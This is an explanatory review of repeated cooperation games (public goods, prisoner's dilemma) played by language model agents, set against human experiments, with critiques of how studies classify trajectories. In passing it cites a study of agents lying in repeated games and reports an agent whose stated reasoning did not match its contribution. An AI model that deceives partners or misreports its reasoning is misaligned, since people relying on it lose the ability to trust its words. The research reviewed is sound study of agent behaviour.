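# How cooperation changes over repeated rounds among language model agents

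## What is a repeated cooperation game, and how do people usually play it?

In a repeated cooperation game, the same players choose in every round between doing what benefits them most individually and giving something up so that the others gain more than the giver loses. Economists and psychologists have run such games with people for decades, mostly to find out when groups cooperate without being forced to. More recently, researchers have run them with language model agents, which are programs in which a large language model, the sort of system behind a chatbot, reads a description of the situation and picks the next move. Jung, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *SODE*, a framework for testing the social behavior of such agents, describe them as moving into work as negotiators, teammates and mediators, where the same parties deal with each other repeatedly.

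Jung and colleagues also object that most earlier work on these agents reports totals, such as the average score or win rate, even though very different strategies can produce identical scores. An average also omits the order of events. If each member of one group contributes 1 token in the first round, 3 in the second, and so on up to 19 in the tenth, while another group starts at 19 and falls to 1, both groups average 10. The difference matters to anyone deciding whether to leave one of these groups running for another ten rounds. A run is one complete play of the game by one set of agents, and its trajectory is the sequence of levels over the rounds. Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) compared models by trajectory in *Corrupted by Reasoning* and found four distinct patterns.

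### The two games that most studies use

The prisoner's dilemma has two players. Each chooses to cooperate or to defect, without seeing the other's choice. Jung and colleagues use the standard payoffs (the first number in each cell goes to the player whose choices label the rows):

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Defect** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

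A player who defects gets 5 instead of 3 against a cooperator and 1 instead of 0 against a defector, so defecting gets more whatever the partner does. But if both players defect for this reason, each gets 1, when they could have had 3 each by cooperating. Taking turns exploiting each other is also worse than cooperating, because alternating between 5 and 0 averages 2.5 a round. The cooperation rate in this game is the share of choices that are "cooperate".

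The public goods game extends the same conflict to a group and lets players cooperate by degrees. In the version that Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter (2008), in *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies*, ran in sixteen places around the world, each of four players receives 20 tokens in every round and decides how many to put into a common pot. Every token in the pot pays 0.4 tokens to each of the four players, including those who put in nothing. So a player who contributes g tokens earns

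20 − g + 0.4 × (the sum of all four contributions).

A player who gives one more token gets 0.4 back, a net loss of 0.6. The other three players also receive 0.4 each, so the group earns 1.6 from a token that would have been worth 1 if kept. Each player ends the round with 32 tokens if all four give everything, and with 20 if nobody gives. A free rider (someone who contributes nothing) among three full contributors does best, ending with 44 tokens while the others get 24.

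Some papers describe the game by a multiplier instead. *Culture and Cooperation* (Gächter, Herrmann and Thöni, 2010) presents the same rules as a pot that grows by a factor of 1.6 and is then split four ways. The return on a token also depends on group size, so comparing studies requires both numbers. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues also multiply by 1.6, but they have seven agents, and when all seven share one pot, a token returns only about 0.23 to its giver. The giver then loses about 0.77 per token instead of 0.6, so the temptation to free ride is stronger even though the multiplier is the same.

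### How a language model takes part

The experimenter presents the game to the model as text. In Jung and colleagues' setup, a fixed opening prompt gives the model the rules and its role. Before each move, another prompt gives it the history so far, and the model answers with a single letter for "cooperate" or "defect", which a program reads and scores. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues also ask for a written justification of each decision. The other players may be copies of the same model (self-play) or a scripted partner that follows a fixed rule.

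In these experiments the model does not change between rounds, whereas a person who plays ten rounds accumulates memories, irritation and a changed opinion of the others. Only the prompt differs from one round to the next, along with chance in how the model picks its words. Apart from chance, then, any rise or fall in cooperation has to come from the text of the prompt, which includes the wording of the rules, the horizon (what the players read about the length of the game) and the history length (how many past rounds the prompt shows). Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues show each agent its own decisions, reasoning and results from the previous five rounds, together with anonymous data on everyone else, and they shuffle the other agents' labels every round. An agent in round 12 therefore no longer sees its own round 6. It can respond to the level of giving in the group, but it cannot follow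 a particular free rider from round to round.

### What game theory predicts

If both players know that a prisoner's dilemma will last ten rounds, they can work out their moves by starting from the last round, a method called backward induction. In round 10, each player earns more by defecting and has no future cooperation to protect, so both defect. Cooperating in round 9 can't change that outcome, so both defect there too. The same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Both players therefore defect throughout and earn 10 points each, compared with 30 each if they had always cooperated. In a public goods game with a known last round, the same reasoning leads to zero contributions in every round.

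This chain of reasoning holds only if each player is selfish, believes the others are too, and expects them to reason the same way. *Why Free Ride?* (Andreoni, 1988), following an argument by Kreps and colleagues (1982), explains that a selfish player who suspects the others haven't worked out the logic has a reason to cooperate early, to avoid teaching it to them, and to stop near the end. Cooperation that declines over the rounds can therefore be rational even in a game with a known end.

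Without a known last round, the backward argument has nowhere to begin. Suppose that after every round the game continues with probability p, and that a player meets a partner who uses permanent retaliation, also called grim trigger: cooperate until the other side defects once, then defect forever. A player who always cooperates with this partner expects

3 + 3p + 3p² + … = 3 / (1 − p).

A player who defects now collects 5 once, and from then on both sides defect, for 1 point a round:

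5 + p + p² + … = 5 + p / (1 − p).

Cooperating is at least as good if 3 / (1 − p) ≥ 5 + p / (1 − p). Multiplying both sides by 1 − p gives 3 ≥ 5 − 4p, so p must be at least one half. Defecting gains 2 points now and loses 2 points in every later round, so the gain and loss are equal when players expect one later round on average, which is the case at p = 1/2. The public goods game above has the same threshold because a player who drops out of full cooperation gains 12 tokens once (44 instead of 32) and loses 12 in each later round (20 instead of 32).

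Above the threshold, mutual cooperation can be an equilibrium, meaning neither player gains by departing from it alone. It is never the only equilibrium, because the best reply to a partner who always defects is to defect too, however long the game may last. The theory can therefore show when cooperation could survive, but not whether it will. Human behavior fits this fairly well. *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* (Dal Bó and Fréchette, 2016), a survey of such experiments, finds that cooperation is more likely to arise when an equilibrium can support it. But *Facing the Grim Truth*, a study of people playing against computer opponents, notes that a significant share of people always defect even when the continuation probability is high enough for grim trigger to work.

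### A simple response rule

Neither prediction describes how a group gets from its first round to its tenth. For that it helps to have a rule for how each player responds to the others, and the simplest useful one is

next contribution = a + b × (the others' average contribution in the last round).

Here a is what a player gives even if the others gave nothing, and b measures conditional cooperation, or how much more a player gives when the others have given more. If everyone in a group has the same a and b, the group's average follows the same formula from round to round, even if the members started at different levels.

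If a = 0 and b = 0.9, everyone gives slightly less than they last saw. A group that starts at 10 tokens goes to 9, then 8.1, then 7.3, and is under 4 by the tenth round, even though nobody is a free rider or has turned against cooperation. If a = 5 and b = 0.5, a group that starts at 20 goes to 15, 12.5 and 11.25, while a group that starts at 0 goes to 5, 7.5 and 8.75. Both settle at 10, as does a group from any other starting point. In general, when b is between 0 and 1, the group settles at a resting level of a / (1 − b), and its remaining distance from that level is multiplied by b each round. If a is raised to 2 while b stays at 0.9, the resting level becomes 20, so the group that declined from 10 now builds up instead. The direction depends on whether the group starts above or below its resting level, so it can't be predicted just from knowing that players are conditional cooperators,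 or even exactly how strongly they respond.

Experimenters can measure the rule directly. Fischbacher and Gächter (2009), in *Social Preferences, Beliefs and the Dynamics of Free Riding in Public Good Experiments*, asked 140 students in Zurich how much they would give for each possible average contribution by the others, from 0 to 20. Their answers affected how much real money they earned. The average schedule had a = 0.956 and b = 0.425. Teo (2026), in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, asked the same kind of question of Qwen 2.5, a family of open models from Alibaba that are small by current standards. The slope b rose with model size, from 0.12–0.23 at 1.5 billion parameters to 0.25–0.34 at 7 billion and 0.47–0.70 at 32 billion, with the value in each range depending on how much randomness the sampling allowed. Teo compares these with a human range of 0.5 to 0.7.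 That range covers only conditional cooperators, whereas the Zurich figure averages over everyone, including free riders, which is probably why it is lower.

The rule depends only on the previous round, not on how many rounds remain, so it cannot produce a sudden drop in cooperation at a known end.

### How people play, and why their cooperation declines

People start by contributing more than backward induction predicts, then contribute less as the game goes on. Fehr and Gächter (1999), in *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments*, cite a survey of twelve earlier public goods experiments in which first-round contributions averaged between 40 and 60 percent of the endowment. In Andreoni's experiment, with five players and 50 tokens each, members of fixed groups gave 24.1 tokens in round 1 and 5.8 in round 10, with over a third of that drop coming in the last round. Andreoni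 also cites earlier experiments that found the same decline when people did not know how long the game would last, which is evidence against backward induction as the main cause.

Students in St. Gallen, Switzerland, who took part in the study by Herrmann and colleagues provide a convenient comparison for language models. Using 96 people's choices in each of ten rounds, Teo calculates that their contributions fell by 0.91 tokens a round. The students averaged 10.1 tokens over the whole game, so a straight line through the data would run from about 14 tokens to about 6. This pool therefore seems to have started well above the usual half, and it had further to fall. Averages across the sixteen pools ranged from 4.9 tokens in Melbourne to 11.5 in Copenhagen, but contributions fell in almost all of them. The downward trend in humans is about as well established as anything in this field, but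 the figure of 0.91 comes from one group of Swiss students.

Fischbacher and Gächter attribute the fall in contributions more to conditional cooperators than to free riders. Most conditional cooperators match only part of what they expect others to give. In their study, 55 percent of participants were conditional cooperators and 23 percent were free riders. Another 12 percent raised their contributions with the others' up to a point and then lowered them, and the rest fitted no type.

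The same 140 people played ten rounds in groups that changed every round, while also stating how much they expected the others to give. Contributions fell in all six sessions, with the trend going from just under 8 tokens to about 2. The stated schedules alone would have produced a much steeper fall. With a = 0.956 and b = 0.425, the response rule takes a group from 8 tokens to 4.4, then 2.8, then 2.1. The actual decline was slower for two reasons. People updated their expectations slowly, because they combined what they had just seen with what they had believed before. They also gave more than their schedules implied, though not enough to fully match what they expected others to give. Combined, the paper's estimates imply that a typical player gave about 0.77 tokens more for each extra token they expected others to give.

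Fischbacher and Gächter then simulated the game, changing one factor at a time. When simulated players formed expectations as the real ones did but contributed as much as they expected others to, contributions stayed flat. Pessimism therefore did not cause the decline; expectations fell because contributions did. Simulated players with the real schedules and real expectations closely tracked the actual decline. Even when every player had the same average schedule, which left no free riders, contributions fell at nearly the same pace until close to the end. This is the a = 0, b = 0.9 example with measured values.

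This result may not carry over directly to language models. The experiment changed the groups each round to remove most of the reason to invest in a good relationship. Most agents in the studies that follow keep the same partners, as the students in St. Gallen did, so their behavior can reflect strategic motives as well as imperfect matching.

#### Restarts and punishment

If people gave less over time because they were learning that free riding earns more, the lesson should stick. Andreoni tested this by unexpectedly telling 35 participants after round 10 that they would play another ten rounds, though he stopped after three. In the fixed groups, giving in round 11 returned to within 0.2 tokens of its round 1 level and held up over the next two rounds much as it had the first time. In groups that changed every round, giving rose from 9.9 to 14.5 tokens and then fell to 5.3 by round 13. Simple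 learning cannot explain the recovery in the fixed groups. Neither can the one-round response rule, under which a group that gave little in round 10 should continue from that level. People evidently treated the announcement as a fresh start and expected each other to give more. For a language model agent, the effect of a restart would depend on whether the prompt still shows the earlier rounds, since an agent that cannot see them is in the same position as one playing its first round.

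It is still unclear how much of people's cooperation is strategic. Andreoni found that people gave less in fixed groups than in changing ones, the opposite of what we would expect if they were cooperating strategically. Croson's replication, *Partners and strangers revisited* (1996), also ruled out simple learning, but its results were compatible with strategic play.

Punishment changes how contributions develop far more than a restart does. Fehr and Gächter let players see each other's contributions after every round and pay to reduce the earnings of anyone they chose. In their ten fixed groups, this option raised the average contribution from 7.5 tokens to 17.0. Contributions fell to 3.2 tokens by the final round without punishment and rose to 18.2 with it. The effect appeared whichever condition the group played first. If all players were selfish, the option should make no difference,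 because nobody would pay to punish in the last round or, by backward induction, in any earlier one. Players punished low contributors most heavily, which gave them a reason to give more, and people who only wanted to match the others then had higher contributions to match.

Herrmann and colleagues found that punishment raised cooperation in eleven of their sixteen participant pools and made no significant difference in the other five. The average contribution rose from 10.1 to 16.7 tokens in St. Gallen, but went from 6.4 to 5.7 in Athens. In pools where punishment didn't raise cooperation, people often spent tokens punishing those who had given as much as they had or more, possibly as revenge for earlier punishment. When Nikiforakis let punished players punish their punishers, contributions declined about as fast as they do without punishment.

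## What patterns have been found in groups of language model agents?

A rise from 1 token to 19 and a fall from 19 to 1 are only two of the ways in which a public goods group can average 10 tokens over ten rounds. Each number below is what the members of a group gave on average in one round, out of 20 tokens each:

| Pattern | Rounds 1 to 10 |
|---|---|
| Buildup | 1, 3, 5, 7, 9, 11, 13, 15, 17, 19 |
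| Gradual decline | 19, 17, 15, 13, 11, 9, 7, 5, 3, 1 |
| Stable middling level | 10, 10, 10, 10, 10, 10, 10, 10, 10, 10 |
| Alternation | 20, 0, 20, 0, 20, 0, 20, 0, 20, 0 |
| Endgame drop | 11, 11, 11, 11, 11, 11, 11, 11, 11, 1 |

A buildup is a rise in cooperation over the rounds. A group that gives 19 tokens in both round 1 and round 10 is very cooperative but shows no buildup. A gradual decline is a fall in cooperation spread over many rounds, whether or not the players know when the game will end. An endgame drop is a sudden fall in the last round or last few rounds when the players know when the game will end. Both count as unraveling, the loss of cooperation during a game. A stable middling level means that contributions hardly change and stay well above zero and well below the maximum. Alternation is repeated switching between cooperation and defection within a run.

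Average earnings can't be used to tell these groups apart either. In the four-player game described above, each contributed token adds 0.6 tokens to the group's total regardless of the round, so the members of all five groups would finish with 260 tokens on average.

Groups of agents can have similar average payoffs but opposite trajectories. *When Agents Lie* (2026), a study of deception in repeated games, includes a ten-round public goods game and gives the average payoff in each round. Groups of Claude agents averaged 5.59 a round and groups of Llama agents 5.38, a gap of 4 percent. But the Claude groups rose from 5.00 in the first round to 6.07 in the last, while the Llama groups fell from 5.99 to 5.21. Groups of GPT agents stayed nearly flat, starting at 5.12 and ending at 5.03. These figures are payoffs rather than contributions, but in a standard public goods game a group's average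 payoff rises and falls with what its members contribute.

### Four types of group

Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues offer the fullest classification of such trajectories. In their experiment, seven agents running on the same model play 15 rounds. In each round, an agent first joins one of two institutions, only one of which (the sanctioning institution) allows rewards and punishments. It then receives 20 tokens and decides how many to put into its institution's pot, which is multiplied by 1.6 and split equally among that institution's members. Finally, every agent receives another 20 tokens, which members of the sanctioning institution can spend on each other. Each token spent either adds one token to another member's earnings or takes away three.

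If all seven agents join the same institution, contribute everything and punish nobody, each earns 20 × 1.6 + 20 = 52 tokens in the round. If nobody contributes, each earns 20 + 20 = 40. Gürerk and colleagues gave people the same kind of choice in 2006. Most participants ended up in the sanctioning institution, and the average contribution was 18.3 tokens, so the decline that people usually show without sanctions is the wrong human benchmark here.

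The choice of institution also changes the incentive to free ride, because the return on a contributed token depends on how many agents share the pot. Each token returns 0.23 tokens to its contributor with all seven agents in one institution, 0.8 with two, and 1.6 with one, who therefore faces no dilemma. Contributions can therefore change during a run partly because agents move between institutions.

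The experiment covered nine model configurations between January and March 2025, all of them old by now. Four were ordinary chat models. The other five were reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, including OpenAI's o3-mini at three levels of reasoning effort. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues sorted them into four types:

| Type | Model | Average contribution | Choices of 15 tokens or more | Choices of 5 tokens or fewer | Runs |
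|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Increasingly cooperative | Llama-3.3-70B | 18.7 | 92% | 0% | 5 |
| Increasingly cooperative | GPT-4o-mini | 14.9 | 83% | 0% | 5 |
| Increasingly cooperative | DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 77% | 0% | 5 |
| Increasingly cooperative | GPT-4o | 13.7 | 53% | 0% | 5 |
| Increasingly defecting | o1-mini | 5.4 | 24% | 69% | 5 |
| No change | o3-mini-medium | 11.1 | 11% | 0% | 5 |
| No change | o3-mini-low | 9.3 | 0% | 7% | 5 |
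| Unstable | o3-mini-high | 12.6 | 66% | 30% | 1 |
| Unstable | o1-preview | 9.2 | 44% | 51% | 1 |

The paper describes increasingly cooperative groups as reaching high contributions, with nearly all members choosing the sanctioning institution. Increasingly defecting groups abandon that institution and end up contributing nothing. "No change" groups stay at a middling level, and "unstable" groups alternate between levels. No type corresponds to a drop in the final rounds, probably because the prompts printed in the paper give the current round's number but not the last round's.

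On average, o3-mini-low gave 9.3 tokens and o1-preview gave 9.2, but their individual choices were distributed differently. In 93 percent of its choices, o3-mini-low gave between 5 and 15 tokens. Of the 105 choices in o1-preview's single run, 54 were for 5 tokens or fewer, 46 were for 15 or more, and only 5 fell in between. These counts don't prove that agents alternated between high and low amounts, since three agents who always give 20 tokens and four who never give anything would produce similar counts.

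### The reasons the agents gave

Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues used GPT-4o, which was also one of the players, to sort the agents' written justifications into 15 categories, which could overlap. Arguments that a choice would foster cooperation appeared in 91.5 percent of the increasingly cooperative agents' justifications for their contributions and in 28.1 percent of the increasingly defecting agents'. The defecting agents were much more likely to appeal to equilibrium reasoning (35.9 percent against 3.6) or to say they would live off what others gave (28.3 percent against 0.1).

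Both cooperative and defecting agents usually gave economic arguments of some kind. These appeared in 86 percent of the cooperative agents' justifications and 92 percent of the defecting agents', a difference within the margin of error. A Llama-3.3-70B agent, for example, justified giving all 20 tokens partly by arguing that larger project earnings would raise its own payoff. In a group of seven, giving more raises an agent's own payoff only if it changes what the others do, for instance by leading them to reward it. The two types' justifications were much more alike when the decision was about rewards and punishments, with social arguments appearing in 91 percent of the cooperative agents' justifications and 83 percent of the defecting agents'.

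The 63-point gap is weak evidence about what causes cooperation. Only one model, o1-mini, makes up the increasingly defecting type, so the gap may partly reflect how o1-mini writes. An agent that has decided to give nothing can also hardly say it did so to foster cooperation, so the justification may follow from the choice. And because the prompts repeat an agent's recent reasoning, an argument made once can easily reappear in later rounds and be counted again.

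Stated reasons and choices don't always match either. In the last round, one o1-preview agent wrote about contributing 20 tokens and then contributed 10.

Some of the finer percentages are unusable. For contribution decisions by the defecting agents, the paper reports 6.3 percent for all risk-related arguments combined, but 20.8 percent for risk aversion alone, which is one of those arguments. The impossible figure is one of many reported without a confidence interval, and several of those are identical across types. The figures behind the 63-point gap do have confidence intervals, which are far apart.

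### How well the four types hold up

The types are based on the shape of each model's average contribution over the rounds, and no numerical cutoff defines a rising, falling or unstable curve. An average over several agents and runs can have a shape that no single agent or run has. Suppose that in each of ten runs, every agent gives 20 tokens a round until contributions drop to zero, after round 1 in the first run, after round 2 in the second, and so on. The average then falls by 2 tokens a round, although no run declines gradually. Similarly, two runs that alternate between 20 and 0, one starting at 20 and the other at 0, have a constant average of 10.

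Something similar probably explains o1-mini's decline. Only 35 of its 525 choices were between 5 and 15 tokens, so its agents mostly gave a lot or hardly anything. The one o1-mini agent that the paper quotes at length gave 10 tokens in round 1, but other agents punished it, leaving it with a payoff of about −10.7 for the round. In round 2 it moved to the institution without punishment and gave nothing, and it was still free riding in round 10. If the other agents behaved like this one, the average fell because more and more of them switched to free riding. This would differ from the human decline, in which most people keep giving a bit less than they expect others to give.

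Averaging over time can also hide a pattern. *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026) compares models with people over 100 rounds and plots ten-round rolling averages. Any ten consecutive rounds of strict alternation contain five of cooperation and five of defection, so the plot would show a flat line at 50 percent. The study also keeps the choices from every round, which are needed to distinguish alternation from a steady cooperation rate near 50 percent.

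#### The two unstable models had one run each

The unstable type has the least evidence. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues call only o1-preview and o3-mini-high unstable, and they ran each of these models once, compared with five times for every other model. They limited the runs because of the cost, which was about $55 per run for o1-preview and $0.19 for GPT-4o-mini.

This may not be a coincidence, since a curve based on one run is bumpier than an average of five. Suppose every agent gave either 0 or 20 tokens at random in each round. The standard deviation from round to round would be 3.8 tokens for the average of the seven agents in one run, but only 1.7 tokens for the average of the 35 agents in five runs. The single-run curve would look much less stable even though the agents behaved the same way.

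The swings in o1-preview's behavior are probably not all noise, because in the quoted passages it gives reasons for leaving the sanctioning institution in round 4 and for contributing fully there in round 9. But the paper attributes these passages to one agent, and according to them that agent was in both institutions in round 8, so they can't be an accurate record of a single trajectory.

The model o3-mini is classed as "no change" at low and medium reasoning effort and as "unstable" at high effort. More reasoning may have made its play less steady, or the single run may have made it look that way. The data can't separate these explanations, but repeating the high-effort condition would help. By comparison, *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (2025), which includes public goods games among three agents, ran each combination of model, language and multiplier ten times.

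#### "Increasingly cooperative" covers several different courses

Llama-3.3-70B agents quickly became more cooperative. They gave fewer than 15 tokens in only 41 of 525 choices, and the first round alone included 35 choices across the five runs. The agent that the paper quotes gave 10 tokens in round 1, 18 in round 3 and 20 in round 6. A hypothetical group that gave 10, 14, 18, 19 and then 20 in each remaining round would average 18.7, the same as the real groups. Llama's cooperation was therefore high for most of the game and had almost no room to increase.

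GPT-4o's contributions stayed closer to the middle, averaging 13.7 tokens with a standard deviation of 1.7. If all of that variation came from a steady rise, contributions would have gone from about 11 tokens to about 16.5. The rise would have been smaller if contributions also varied for other reasons.

GPT-4o-mini fits the description of its type poorly. Its agents chose the sanctioning institution only 59 percent of the time, and they earned 41.4 tokens a round, barely more than the 40 they would have earned if nobody had contributed. Given their contributions, they should have earned about 49. Under the rules of the game, only punishment can explain the shortfall, because a reward moves a token from one agent to another, while a token spent on punishment reduces the group's total by four.

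Teo measures the level of contributions separately from their direction. The opening level is the contribution in round 1, and the settling level is the average over rounds 6 to 10. Teo expresses decline as a share of the opening contribution. In Teo's experiment, contributions by the Qwen 2.5 models stayed flat or rose at every model size. Similar measures would distinguish Llama's early jump in the data of Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues from a slow rise or a high start.

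#### Runs of the same model can differ

The label "no change" fits at least one run of o3-mini-medium, in which all seven agents gave exactly 10 tokens in every round. The agent that the paper quotes from this run neither rewarded nor punished anyone. With no punishment, such a group earns 46 tokens per agent per round. The model averaged 41.5 over its five runs, so the other four must have averaged about 40. Since 11 percent of the model's choices were for 15 tokens or more, some of those four runs included contributions far above 10. The flat average does not show these higher contributions or the punishment that wiped out most of their benefit.

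Plots of individual runs would show how often this happens, but the paper has none for the main experiment. It does plot individual runs from its robustness tests, which cover only Llama-3.3-70B and o1-mini. These tests changed the multiplier, the cost and strength of punishment, the number of tokens and the wording of the prompt, with one run per condition. Llama gave 86 to 95 percent of its tokens in every variation of the game's parameters, and o1-mini gave 7 to 50 percent.

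The contrast between the two models is therefore fairly robust. It is much less clear how each condition affects o1-mini. Its contributions were lowest when the multiplier was 2.5, which makes contributing less costly than in the original game, but with only one run, it's impossible to tell whether this was chance. Describing the game as a community project in the prompt reduced the share of free-riding choices from 69 to 46 percent. The tests didn't include the unstable or "no change" models, so they can't support the classification as a whole.

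### What other classifications sort

Other researchers have divided players into types, but not always by trajectory. Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, classifies models both by how their cooperation changes up to a known last round and, separately, by how they respond to their partner's previous move. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Memory Curse*, test whether combinations of a model and a game keep cooperation at 95 percent or more however many past rounds the agents can see. *Identifying Latent Intentions via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a clustering algorithm to group individual human players whose contributions followed similar trajectories.

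| Classification | Names of the types | What it sorts | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues | Increasingly cooperative, increasingly defecting, no change, unstable | Models | Trajectory, averaged for each model |
| Affonso, endgame | Terminal cooperator, strategic exploiter, unconditional defector | Models | Trajectory, averaged for each model |
| Affonso, reciprocity | Strict reciprocator, grudge-holder, unconditional defector, anti-reciprocator | Models | Response rule |
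| Liu and colleagues | Memory Immune, Memory Cursed | Combinations of a model and a game | Cooperation rate at each history length |
| *Identifying Latent Intentions via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* | Free riders, alternators, threshold switchers, farsighted free riders, unconditional co-operators, consistent co-operators | Individual people | Trajectory of each person |

When Liu and colleagues describe cooperation as decaying, they usually mean that it is lower in games where agents see many past rounds than in games where they see few. Cooperation could be lower with a long history and still stay level from the first round to the last, so the memory labels don't directly describe how it changes during a game.

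A response rule doesn't determine a trajectory either, because the players' first moves also matter. Two perfect reciprocators, who each copy the other's last move, cooperate throughout if both start by cooperating and never cooperate if both start by defecting. If one starts by cooperating and the other by defecting, each alternates between the two moves for the rest of the game.

Sorting individuals into types, as *Identifying Latent Intentions via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* does, would be the most useful addition to the work on language models. It could show, for example, whether cooperation among o1-mini agents declines because individual agents stop cooperating at different times. But the types depend on the game. The study covers games of 7, 10, 20 and 30 rounds, and some types don't appear at every length.

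Studies also classify the same model in ways that seem incompatible. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues classify Llama-3.3-70B as increasingly cooperative, and Liu and colleagues list it among the models that cooperate consistently across several games. In Affonso's data, it is the only anti-reciprocator, meaning that it rarely cooperates, and even less often after its partner has cooperated. Llama must have behaved differently across the experiments, not just been classified differently, because agents that responded to cooperation as they did in Affonso's data could not have kept a group of seven close to 20 tokens.

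## Why does cooperation build up or stay high in some groups?

A group that cooperates a lot late in a game either built up to that level or started near it. The Llama agents studied by Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues did some of both, with an early jump in cooperation. The experiment can't show whether rewards and punishments caused the jump, because every run allowed them.

The growing record of other agents' contributions can explain why cooperation rises, but high cooperation in the first round has to come from the model's training or the opening prompt. Distinguishing a rise from a high start requires the first-round level of cooperation as well as the average, and several of the experiments below report only the average.

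### Members who always cooperate

The best evidence of true buildup comes from groups with a few members who always cooperate. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Social Catalysts, Not Moral Agents*, had ten players play a public goods game for ten rounds. In some groups, one or two of the ten were simple programs that contributed everything they had in every round. The other members ran on GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash or DeepSeek-V3. The researchers also varied whether agents saw each member's contribution or only the average, and whether the prompt described the game as lasting ten rounds or as indefinite. They ran each combination three times, for a total of 108 sessions.

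The pot triples and the ten members split it equally, so each member gets back 0.3 tokens for every token they contribute. Members also keep their earnings and can contribute them in later rounds, which makes token counts a misleading measure of cooperation. For example, if every agent in a group without fixed cooperators gives 55 percent of its wealth in round 1 and 3.1 percentage points less in each later round, the share falls to 27 percent by round 10, but the average contribution grows from 5.5 tokens to about 670. Hu and colleagues therefore compare shares of wealth. They also exclude the fixed cooperators' own contributions from the results.

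| Fixed cooperators | Estimated change per round | Share in round 10 at that rate | Share in round 10 under a simple response rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −3.1 points | 27% | 21% |
| 1 of 10 | −0.2 points | 53% | 51% |
| 2 of 10 | +1.2 points | 66% | 66% |

The last two columns start from 55 percent, roughly where the groups without fixed cooperators began. The final column uses the response rule from the first section with a = 0 and b = 0.9, so each agent gives 90 percent of the average share that the other nine gave in the last round. If two of those nine always give everything and the other seven give a share c, the agent next gives

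0.9 × (2 + 7c) / 9 = 0.2 + 0.7c,

which settles at 67 percent. With one fixed cooperator the formula becomes 0.1 + 0.8c, which settles at 50 percent, and with none the group declines toward zero. The value 0.9 comes from the earlier example and not from this experiment, but it gets close to all three results. Agents that always respond in the same way can therefore decline, hold steady or build up, depending only on how many members never give less. None of them has to become more trusting.

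The changes in the table apply most directly to DeepSeek-V3, the baseline in the statistical analysis. Gemini's estimated trend was 4.4 points a round higher than DeepSeek-V3's, enough for cooperation to build up slowly even without fixed cooperators, while GPT-4.1's was 1.4 points lower. Showing every member's contribution added 3.1 points a round to the trend, about as much as one fixed cooperator did. The three runs of each condition may be nearly identical, because Hu and colleagues set the models to pick the most likely word each time.

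#### Did the agents become less generous?

Hu and colleagues asked every agent to predict how much the others would contribute. In groups with two fixed cooperators, agents underestimated the others' contributions by 5.0 points more than in groups without any, and their own contributions fell 4.1 points further below their predictions. Hu and colleagues interpret these results as pessimism and free riding.

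Much of this result follows from arithmetic. The two numbers must add up to the change in the gap between what agents give and what the others give. Without fixed cooperators, that gap averages zero, because every agent is also one of the "others". Adding two members who always give 100 percent makes the average negative unless all the agents give 100 percent too. If the agents give 59 percent on average, they are 41 points short of full cooperation, and the gap is two ninths of that, or 9.1 points, which is the sum of the two reported numbers. The experiment can show how the gap divides between predictions and choices, but the gap itself isn't a sign that agents became less willing to cooperate.

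#### What happened without the fixed cooperators

After round 10, each agent played one more game, keeping only a summary of its beliefs from the earlier rounds. The prompt said that the other players were nine strangers, that contributions would not be recorded and that there would be no further rounds. Agents that had played with fixed cooperators did not give significantly more than those that hadn't. The amount given depended mostly on the model. DeepSeek-V3 gave about 4.1 of 10 tokens, Gemini gave much more and GPT-4.1 gave very little. GPT-4.1 gave more only if it had played with two fixed cooperators in a game where contributions were visible.

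The cooperation did not carry over to strangers, but this doesn't show whether it would have lasted in the original group. Hu and colleagues never removed the fixed cooperators from a group that was still playing. Their final game removed them along with the familiar partners, the history of play and the prospect of future rounds.

### Rules that make cooperation pay

Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoopEval*, compared several ways of changing the rules so that even a selfish player could do best by cooperating. They tested six model configurations, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and two versions of Gemini 3 Flash, and prompted every agent to maximize its own points. The agents played four games, including the prisoner's dilemma and a three-player public goods game. In the third game, the traveler's dilemma, two players each name a number from 2 to 5. If the numbers match,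 both players earn that number. Otherwise both earn the lower number, plus 2 for the player who named it and minus 2 for the other. In the fourth, the trust game, one player decides whether to invest while the other decides whether to share the returns.

When agents played each game once with no added rules, the newer models nearly always defected. Only GPT-4o, the oldest model, cooperated about half the time, though it still free rode in about 80 percent of its public goods decisions.

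Tewolde and colleagues then added one of four arrangements:

- **Repetition.** The same players meet again with a probability of 80 percent after each round and see the last three rounds.
- **Reputation.** The game continues in the same way, but partners change every round. Agents see their new partner's recent record or, in a fuller version, the records of that partner's earlier partners too.
- **Mediation.** Agents can let a program choose for them. It might, for example, cooperate for everyone if all players use it and defect for its users otherwise.
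- **Contracts.** Agents can agree to pay each other depending on what each one does.

The table shows average payoffs on a scale from 0 percent, where everyone defected, to 100 percent, where everyone cooperated. The figures for single games follow from the paper's payoffs.

| Arrangement | All four games | Prisoner's dilemma | Public goods | Traveler's dilemma | Trust game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
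| None | 7% | 10% | 3% | 6% | 9% |
| Repetition | 59% | 77% | 33% | 36% | 89% |
| Reputation | 32% | 41% | 17% | 4% | 67% |
| Reputation, fuller record | 23% | 36% | 10% | 2% | 43% |
| Mediation | 70% | 83% | 47% | 67% | 81% |
| Contracts | 80% | 84% | 88% | 71% | 78% |

With mediation and contracts, the agents agree on the terms and then play a single round, so any effect on cooperation appears in that round and cannot build up. The agents also have little need to trust each other. In the public goods game, 94 percent of the proposed contracts would have made cooperating at least as good as defecting, whatever the others did.

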